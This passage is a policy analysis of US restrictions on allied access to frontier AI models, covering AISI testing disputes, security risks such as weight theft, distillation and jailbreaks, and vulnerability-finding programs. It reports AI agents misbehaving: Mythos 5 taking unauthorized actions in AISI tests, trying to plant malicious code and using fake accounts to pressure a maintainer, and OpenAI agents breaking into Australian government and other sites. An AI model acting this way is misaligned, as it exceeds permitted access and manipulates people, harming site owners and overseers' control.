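This arrangement broke down in September 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without giving it to AISI first. The company said that the model was available only to certain American organizations and that it was working with the US government to add others, including international partners, as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies, but didn't explain why AISI lacked the model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some people in Britain feared frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington.

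On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI wasn't going to get these in advance either, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it the next day, according to Stan.

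#### The reasons for the request

A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared models with partners. The official said the United States goes first "because they're American companies" and that this policy applies to every new frontier model.

Security plausibly justifies a short delay. If a new model can find holes in classified networks within hours, American agencies will want to repair theirs before more people have the model. But AISI doesn't need access to American networks to test a model, and its results can help a developer fix weak safeguards before criminals find them. British networks also need repairs, and an American head start delays that work.

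It is harder to believe that this was a settled policy. AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June. It had also tested Mythos 5, even though the US government had restricted that model to selected American organizations. In the week Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber capability OpenAI rates as "critical". The official's account fits these cases only if American testers had finished with each model before British testers got it.

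Anthropic may also have had its own reason to be cautious. In August, it acknowledged an incident in AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and paused some outside cyber evaluations. The reported White House request is the simpler explanation, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) presents it as the cause. But Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so both reasons could have contributed.

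#### The reversal in October

On October 11, The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. According to the account carried by The Straits Times, developers could again give AISI early access to their models without angering the White House. Butcher names Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, and credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

Britain got its access back without adopting American views on regulation. The day after the report, Narayan was due to argue in a speech that AI companies couldn't be left to regulate themselves. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards, while President Trump preferred to let developers largely police themselves. The administration seems to have been able to accept a tester with different views on regulation, at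 least after a minister had lobbied it.

AISI has since published results on newer models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range the institute had built, a simulated network for practicing attacks. The result shows that AISI can test OpenAI's current models, but it doesn't prove that the institute had them before release, the issue in the September dispute.

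The reversal also only allows developers to share models with AISI, without requiring them to, and the White House could make the same request before the next release. A smaller country, without a well-known institute or a minister who can get Washington's attention, would have had a much harder time persuading the White House to change its position.

### Hard cases

#### An allied company's subsidiary elsewhere

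A hypothetical German company makes control equipment for power grids, and its subsidiary in Vietnam writes part of the software. Germany is a treaty ally and Vietnam isn't, so the subsidiary would fail a test based on its own location but pass one based on its parent's headquarters. The 2025 rule would have applied the headquarters test. A list of trusted companies could leave it unclear whether the subsidiary counts if it named only the German parent.

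The German office could run the model itself and send the results to the subsidiary in Hanoi. The model is more dangerous than the results, and keeping it in Germany would prevent the engineers in Vietnam from using it to plan attacks on other companies. But they wrote the code, so they need to know about its flaws, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be useful to an attacker. Refusing the subsidiary direct access therefore doesn't remove the need to trust it. It would be better to check who in Hanoi will see the results and how they will store them.

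#### A foreign employee of an approved American company

In June, the test for whether a Canadian engineer at a US bank could use Mythos 5 changed from her nationality to her employer. Judging her by her employer is better for most jobs because the bank knows what she works on, can monitor her account and can fire her.

Trusting the employer is riskier if the engineer comes from a country whose intelligence services might threaten her family to make her cooperate. A bank may not be good at noticing such pressure. Officials could ask for extra checks only on the few employees who will use a model with its safeguards lifted, and not on the thousands who use the ordinary version. Nationality would then be one reason to check someone more closely for a sensitive job, but it would not decide the outcome.

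#### An agency that serves 27 states

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, serves all 27 member states. Only ten of them were in the top group in 2025, so officials applying a strict country test might refuse the agency access because of the other 17. If they distrusted even one member's government, the other 26 would also lose the benefit of ENISA's access.

Judging ENISA as an organization is more sensible. The developer can limit access to named staff and check the agency's security. Sharing what the model finds is harder. Suppose it finds a serious flaw in hospital software that all 27 member states use. ENISA exists to help all of them, but telling 27 governments about an unrepaired flaw creates many chances for a leak. ENISA could tell the vendor first and warn the member states once a repair was ready, or earlier if someone was already exploiting the flaw. A rule for handling such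 findings would protect the information better than a dispute over which members deserve trust.

#### A government body that wants to test the model

AISI wants to find out what a model can do and how its safeguards fail. This involves far fewer people than ordinary use, but they need deeper access because they may have to remove safeguards, connect the model to the internet and try to make it misbehave.

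The July incident showed how this can go wrong. Ticong reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, with Mythos 5 involved in 17 of them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) still calls the incident serious and describes extensive work since on the security and monitoring of the institute's test environments.

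The White House could have defended its September request more easily by citing this incident. It could have asked AISI to isolate its tests from the internet and had an outside expert confirm the change before the next model arrived. Instead, the official talked about whose companies they were, which gave the institute nothing to fix. AISI also found the problem in its own tests and published a report on it, and an applicant that does this deserves more trust than one that has no recorded mistakes because it never looked for them.

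### Who sets the standard

The Trump administration increasingly sees a good ally as one that helps the United States win the AI race. Axios describes this as part of a broader approach in which shared values and security interests are no longer enough. Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way in business, citing Britain's reluctance to exploit North Sea energy.

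There is a reasonable case for expecting partners to provide something in return for access, such as minerals, electricity or data centers, because American companies built the models and the United States would suffer if a partner lost control of one. But a partner's contribution does not show whether it can keep a model safe. If Washington gives access in exchange for supplies, it may admit a useful partner with poor security and refuse a careful one that has little to offer.

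Withholding models could also hurt the United States in the AI race, because allies that can't get an American model can increasingly choose a Chinese one. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, who had defended the June order, responded by warning against excessive American restrictions. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to Constantin.

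Allied and partner governments want to help set the standards as well as meet them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included so that countries apply similar controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". An EU delegation was in the United States at the start of July to settle the scope, level and frequency of a technology dialogue that would cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity.

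A shared security standard, with each government accepting audits that the others had approved, would be more realistic than giving dozens of governments a veto over American releases. The United States is unlikely to grant those vetoes, and they would make a review hard to run. The G7 leaders already agreed in Evian to common standards for assessing models, so they could do the same for the organizations that use the models.

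Secrecy is the main obstacle. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) observed that allies outside the White House's testing process can only guess how it works. Washington could publish the security conditions for foreign partners even if the classified threshold has to stay secret. The Danish grid operator could then start meeting those conditions before it applied, and if officials turned it down, it would at least know which one it had failed to meet.

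## Security risks of access in many jurisdictions

The security conditions for a foreign partner should depend on what could go wrong there. Six risks matter most: theft of the model's weights, seizure of the weights by the host state, diversion to someone the developer didn't approve, distillation, misuse after a jailbreak, and late notice of cross-border incidents. The table shows which risks remain under each form of access.

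| Risk | Recipient has the weights | Developer runs the weights in a foreign data center | Hosted in the US, user abroad | Hosted in the US, foreign user in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights abroad | Yes | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| Seizure by the host state | Yes | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| Diversion | Yes, by copying the file | Yes, through accounts | Yes, through accounts | Yes, through accounts |
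| Distillation | Yes, unseen by the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse after a jailbreak | Yes, and the recipient can remove the safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less often |

Hosting a model in the United States removes the first two risks because there are no weights abroad to take. A spy can still try to steal the weights from the American servers, and a foreign government can still force a local customer to hand over the model's answers. The other four risks remain, although the developer can see how customers use the model.

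### Theft and seizure of weights

The risk of theft grows with the number of foreign sites that hold a model's weights. A thief needs only one copy, and each site has its own technicians and suppliers, so the thief can pick the weakest. For example, if a developer keeps the weights at 20 foreign sites, and each has a hypothetical, independent 1 percent chance of theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18 percent.

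The best-known standard for protecting weights comes from RAND, an American research organization. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by the most capable cyber organizations, such as leading intelligence services
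5. the highest-priority operations of the very best of those organizations

RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to limit how many people can access the weights. A developer with data centers in 20 countries would find that advice hard to follow.

AI companies have since adopted some of this. From early 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework used RAND's security levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic strengthened its protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but did not aim to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. The EU's code of practice asks developers to plan for insiders and for outside attackers who don't work for a state. In the United States, BIS never enforced the 2025 standards for storing model weights abroad before they ended.

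Unlike an ordinary thief, a host state can order a data-center operator to open the building, let officials copy the disks and keep this from the developer. The operator's staff live in that country and may go to prison if they refuse. An ally such as Japan has little reason to do this, and it would risk losing access to the next model. But a data center can operate for decades, and a government that is friendly in 2026 may no longer be friendly by 2036.

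The main technical defense against both risks is hardware-protected computing, also called confidential computing. The developer sends the weights abroad in encrypted form and releases the key only after the chip produces a signed report that it is genuine and running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that the operator's staff can't read. This works well against a dishonest technician with a password, but less well against someone who can open the machine. Academic researchers have defeated several such systems with physical access and cheap equipment, and a host state would have the same access and a much bigger budget. The hardware also doesn't stop an approved user from asking the model for harmful things.

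### Diversion and the checks on users

Someone needs only a working account to divert hosted access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

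That is about six requests per account per day, no more than a casual user might send, so a limit on volume would not have stopped these accounts. Most would also have passed a location check, because Anthropic serves both countries. Anthropic had to find the network by looking for patterns across many accounts.

The accounts usually come from resellers known as "transfer stations", which open them with false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic can ask suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. This makes fake accounts more expensive, but it doesn't stop a real person in Osaka from passing the check and then renting out the account, or a thief from stealing an honest customer's account. In one extortion case, criminals stole a company's API keys from its software vendors and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A rule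 about the customer's own security would not have covered this theft, because it happened at the vendors.

Ownership checks have a similar gap. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, presumably because MiniMax wanted to collect their answers. A rule against customers with Chinese owners works only if customers report their owners truthfully or someone investigates. Subsidiaries can also spread access across borders without any deception. For example, an engineer in Munich might share a login with a colleague in another country to finish a job on time.

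Country lists also failed to keep out some of the most dangerous users. Anthropic doesn't serve Russia, but it found a group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, that used Claude in operations against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's country list may still have deterred less determined users, who would not appear in a report about the people it caught. But refusing access to an ally such as Portugal is unlikely to keep out Russian spies, who can already hide their location.

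### Distillation

Distillation is the risk with the most public evidence, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

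The company's September report described much larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods in the table differ, so it is a poor guide to which company distilled fastest. Part of the growth since February may come from better detection. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A company with many programming agents could plausibly use that much for ordinary work.

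Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls, so it has reasons to emphasize the problem. In February, it said it had traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't easily check this evidence, but the US government supports Anthropic's main claim. A joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies, describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, and reports that they also targeted models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

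Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. It also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report says Moonshot's campaign mostly targeted Anthropic's Opus models and doesn't mention Fable. Moonshot would also have had little time to collect the data, because it released Kimi K3 in July and Fable 5 had been online for only about three days before July. These problems cast little doubt on whether the campaigns happened, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for what each model contributed.

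It is also unclear how much distillation helps. According to Just Security, Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, and the Brookings Institution says distillation may partly explain how they get so close with much less computing power. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity even when the collected answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures, but if the finding is right, a developer can't prevent this just by blocking questions about attacks.

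#### What the defenses achieve

Strong safeguards and restricted access seem to help against distillation. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities but gave up because the safeguards made the answers less useful. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it never opened to the public. It may have missed some, but thousands of fake accounts are harder to hide in a program with a few hundred vetted members.

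The three agencies recommend that developers look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. The last recommendation could harm innocent foreign customers. A Japanese utility that runs hundreds of agents on its own code might look like a distiller, and it would not know the model was giving it worse answers. If one of those answers was a repair to a control system, the defense against distillation could leave a flaw unfixed. For approved partners, it would be safer to suspend the account and call the customer.

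None of this stops a company from buying other people's conversations. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had got them from apps and services that connect users to the model. The buyer never opens an account, so the developer has nobody to check. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers these purchases harder to stop than direct attacks.

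Fortune (2026) points out that illicit distillation is hard to distinguish from standard industry practice. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. A French company that trains a small internal model on Claude's answers uses the same technique, and whether it has done anything wrong depends mainly on its contract. A developer that wants to serve allied companies should tell them in advance what they may do with the answers.

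### Misuse after a jailbreak

If a user gets past a hosted model's safeguards, the possible harm depends on what the model can do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AISI, describes two kinds of test of that model's hacking ability. In the first, a model had to break into a small practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

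The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the rise from three to six. The new version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

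The tests probably make real attacks look easier than they are. The networks were small and undefended, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also gave it network access at the start, so it didn't have to break in. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The testers also told the model to attack, so the results show what a criminal might gain from a successful jailbreak but not how likely a jailbreak is.

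AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. At its price of $25 per million input tokens, an attempt that used the whole budget would cost about $2,500 if nearly all of the tokens were input, so a small criminal group could afford many attempts.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate is uncertain because only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and these models completed nearly all of them. Still, OpenAI's newest models had beaten AISI's hardest simulation by December, so security requirements written for a foreign partner in the spring could be out of date by the end of the year.

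Monitoring is the main defense once someone gets past the safeguards. In the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models; the attackers it caught had used less capable ones. This is encouraging, but a company can report only the misuse it notices. Some customers have agreements that Anthropic won't keep their data, and researchers linked to hostile states have abused such agreements to hide their work. Anthropic now wants trusted-user programs for its models' most advanced biology capabilities because its filters can't reliably distinguish drug research from poison development.

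### Late notice and the Medicare breach

A breach in June 2026 showed how slowly a warning can cross a border, even between close allies. One of OpenAI's agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. In Australian time, they were:

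- **June 19:** An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.
- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found in a review of billions of past agent runs.
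- **September 10:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.
- **September 11:** Agency staff saw the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **September 15:** The agency confirmed that the flaw was real.
- **September 19:** The news had reached the prime minister's office, nine days after the email.

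The delay lasted 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government was responsible for the last nine. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, so the direct harm was probably small. But the flaw stayed open all summer, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

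OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation, according to the company's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports. OpenAI agreed that it should have handled its response better and promised to fund better cyber defenses and a local response team. A few days later, it disclosed another hack of an Australian government agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

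The breach is weak evidence against giving Australians access to frontier models, because no Australian customer was involved. OpenAI's own agent reached the website over the internet, and could have done so even if no developer had given Australia access. Countries without access also face this risk, and they may have even less contact with the developer when something goes wrong.

OpenAI was also slow in other cases. Its agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI didn't notice until well after others had contained the attack, according to sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. The first problem in that case was detection, which would have been just as slow within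 a single country.

Remote shut-off is a powerful defense against a misbehaving hosted model, but only once someone notices the problem. It also can't retrieve data that an agent has already taken or disable a copy of the weights that someone else holds. Stored records help investigators if they are kept long enough. If OpenAI had kept its agents' records for only 30 days, as Anthropic normally does with Mythos customers' data, it would have deleted the evidence of the Medicare breach in July, weeks before its review found the incident.

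In October, CISA and the NSA published guidance on securing the closed environments in which developers test models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the most detailed federal guidance on the subject, but it is voluntary. Better isolation would make a repeat of the Medicare breach less likely. A foreign government also needs the developer to promise to warn it within a fixed time, and it needs an office that answers at any hour, because an email to a public inbox is a poor way to report a break-in at a national health agency.

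### Which risks grow with countries and which with users

The risk that weights will be stolen or seized grows with the number of places that hold a copy. A developer can serve 50 countries from American servers without storing weights abroad. If it needs to store them abroad, it could use a few well-protected sites that each serve a whole region, perhaps one in the Netherlands for all its European customers.

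Giving notice gets harder as the number of countries grows, whatever the form of access. If six developers each need a contact in 30 governments, there are 180 relationships to maintain. If each country instead had one emergency office open to all developers, there would be only 30 offices to maintain. Building them would cost little compared with a frontier model.

The risks of distillation, diversion and jailbreaks depend more on users than on countries. A Chinese distiller that can already appear to be in Japan gains little when another country is added, but a million new anonymous accounts would give it many more places to hide, even if all of them were in the United States. Access for 20 named engineers at Denmark's grid operator adds much less risk than a consumer launch in Texas. For a restricted model like Mythos 5, each new organization does add risk, because its staff and suppliers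 have accounts that someone could steal or misuse.

A user's country still matters after an incident because investigators may need help from the local police. Danish police can seize a suspect's computer and share the evidence with the FBI, while police in a hostile state probably won't. Applicants from countries where the police wouldn't help therefore deserve closer review, but this is a poor reason to refuse a careful company in an allied country, especially if the weights never leave the United States.

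## What allies lose when access is withheld

Refusing a careful company in an allied country has a cost, because the flaws it would have found stay in its software. People who want Washington to share frontier models argue roughly as follows:

1. Allies run software and infrastructure that other countries depend on.
2. The best models find flaws in it that defenders would otherwise miss.
3. Rivals will soon have similar models and can look for the same flaws.
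4. Withholding access therefore weakens the whole alliance, including the United States.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that defenders can repair the flaws once they know about them. Events since April have strongly supported the third premise but cast some doubt on this one.

### Do allies need access of their own?

The first premise is hard to dispute. Swift, for example, is headquartered in Belgium and carries payment messages between banks around the world. But allies can benefit from repairs to shared software without using the model themselves.

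This benefit is already visible. In an early update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The South Korean security company AhnLab passed on a list of affected products in its *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)*. A Korean company that runs one of these products, such as the NGINX web server, can install the patch without having used Mythos.

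Open-source software spreads the benefit further, because anyone can read the code. An American team with Mythos can scan a program that Czech engineers maintain and send them the results. If Denmark's grid operator wrote its own control software, an outside team could scan it only if the operator handed over the code. The operator would also have to trust that team with a list of flaws that could be used to switch off Denmark's power. Allies therefore lose most when the organizations without access own private code that other people depend on, and much less when those organizations are ordinary offices running American software.

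### How much better are the best models?

Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026, and some of the individual results were impressive. The internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, with fewer false alarms than human testers produce, according to The Decoder. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. A more thorough search may explain part of that increase, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

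The security writer Bruce Schneier doesn't accept that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he calls the program a "fantastic PR move" and objects, fairly, that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without publishing the details. But Britain's AISI, which has no product to sell, also measured a large jump in hacking ability with Mythos Preview. It measured a similar jump with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month, so Schneier may be right that Mythos was not unique.

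The benefit also depends on the software. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish developer who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, checked five "confirmed" flaws that Mythos had found in it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that after hours of work only one was left, and it was minor. Curl's developers have examined their code very carefully for years. Software that nobody has checked so closely, such as a utility's private control system, probably has more flaws left to find.

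### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Alan Coopersmith, a software engineer, recorded the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
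| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled. Some items in the backlog are not real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them that way. Outside security firms had reviewed another 6,376 findings and confirmed 94 percent, but most of the 37,966 candidates had not had a human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names human checking as the main limit on the work.

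The security company VulnCheck judges the same records much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. KIberblick, a German site about AI, explains why Anthropic's figure is 629. VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counted every flaw for which it knows that maintainers have released a repair. The larger figure is a better measure of repairs, though it doesn't show how many users have installed them. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a reason to prefer its own count.

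VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to answer, because maintainers have to read every report, including those that turn out not to be security flaws. Of 34 published reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl, the project rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

These totals leave out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products, so they can't show how many of the 10,000 flaws from June are still open. Mozilla's experience suggests that partners do better at repairing flaws. It ran the search on its own browser, knew the code and had staff to write the repairs, whereas a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library gets a list of flaws from an outsider and has to fix them in their spare time.

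One reason to give allies direct access is that a program's owner is usually best placed to fix it. Anthropic wrote in June that many partners used Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release. However, access would do little for organizations without enough staff to act on the results. A town's water company with two programmers might get a list of flaws that takes them three years to work through.

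VulnCheck attributes 442 published flaws to Anthropic and so far knows of attacks using only two of them. This suggests that a few months' delay in fixing a typical flaw rarely leads to disaster. It is less reassuring about private systems that nobody has scanned, because VulnCheck's list wouldn't include a flaw there that only an attacker has found.

### How long the American lead lasts

Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The best public check on this prediction comes from AISI's tests of open-weight models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

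AISI measured the gap by finding an older closed model with similar results. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considered the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. It also warned that neither result showed whether open models would soon match the jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

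Early tests suggested that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the top American models in cyberattack ability. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, ExploitBench, in which a model gets a known flaw and has to build a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

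Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model performs about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. By this measure, a Chinese company matched Mythos 5 about four months after Mythos 5 was released, and anyone could download a comparable model about a month later.

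Anthropic's forecast was therefore too cautious about the first Chinese rival. OpenAI was even faster, since GPT-5.5 made its jump in the same month as Mythos Preview. Whether "many" companies have caught up is less certain. The Chinese security company 360 said in June that it had built a domestic counterpart to Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but 360 was describing its own product. Anthropic's worry about missing safeguards also applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its weights are public.

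American companies still lead because they have released stronger models since June. On general ability, rather than hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

#### Is a short lead worth keeping?

A lead of a few months can still be valuable, because most attackers don't have the model during that time. If sharing a model helped China catch up two months sooner, the allies could lose more than they gained.

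AISI describes a frontier model's lead over open-weight models as preparation time, but defenders benefit only if they can use the model during that time. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't have Mythos 5 until September, three months after its release, and Moonshot published the weights of a comparable model in November. ENISA thus spent about three of the five months waiting. Even a 30-day government review before partners get a model uses up about a fifth of a lead this short.

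There is also little sign that giving vetted partners access shortens the lead. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic detected targeted publicly available models, and it saw none against Mythos 5. Giving American agencies a head start of a few weeks is reasonable, but making an allied security agency wait several months wastes most of the advantage that the delay is supposed to protect.

### Losing a model overnight

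A customer can also lose access to a model after building its work around it. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at the British firm Marks & Clerk, said in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that the June order to Anthropic came with little notice, whereas chip controls generally set out restrictions in advance so that businesses can plan. Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the software company APIContext, concluded that organizations should treat AI models as outside dependencies, as they already do with cloud providers.

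Many companies have a plan for a power cut or the failure of a cloud provider. Fewer had one for losing a model, because that had rarely happened. Suppose a Belgian insurer uses Fable 5 to read 10,000 claims a week and loses access to it on a Friday night. By Monday, the insurer needs another model, instructions that work with it and some evidence that the new model doesn't reject valid claims. If it has none of these, it needs a lot of temporary staff to read the claims.

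#### Contract terms

A contract can't make a developer disobey its government. A right to 30 days' notice would have been useless in June, when Anthropic had less than five hours between receiving the letter and switching off the models. The insurer could more usefully ask for automatic transfer to an older model, a refund of prepaid fees and the right to leave without penalty. An automatic transfer would have worked in June because Anthropic's other models stayed online. The insurer should also keep copies of its instructions and test cases so it can try them on another company's model.

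#### A second supplier

Using OpenAI as a backup would have protected the insurer from an order against Anthropic alone, but not if the US government restricted every American developer. Only two weeks after the June order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

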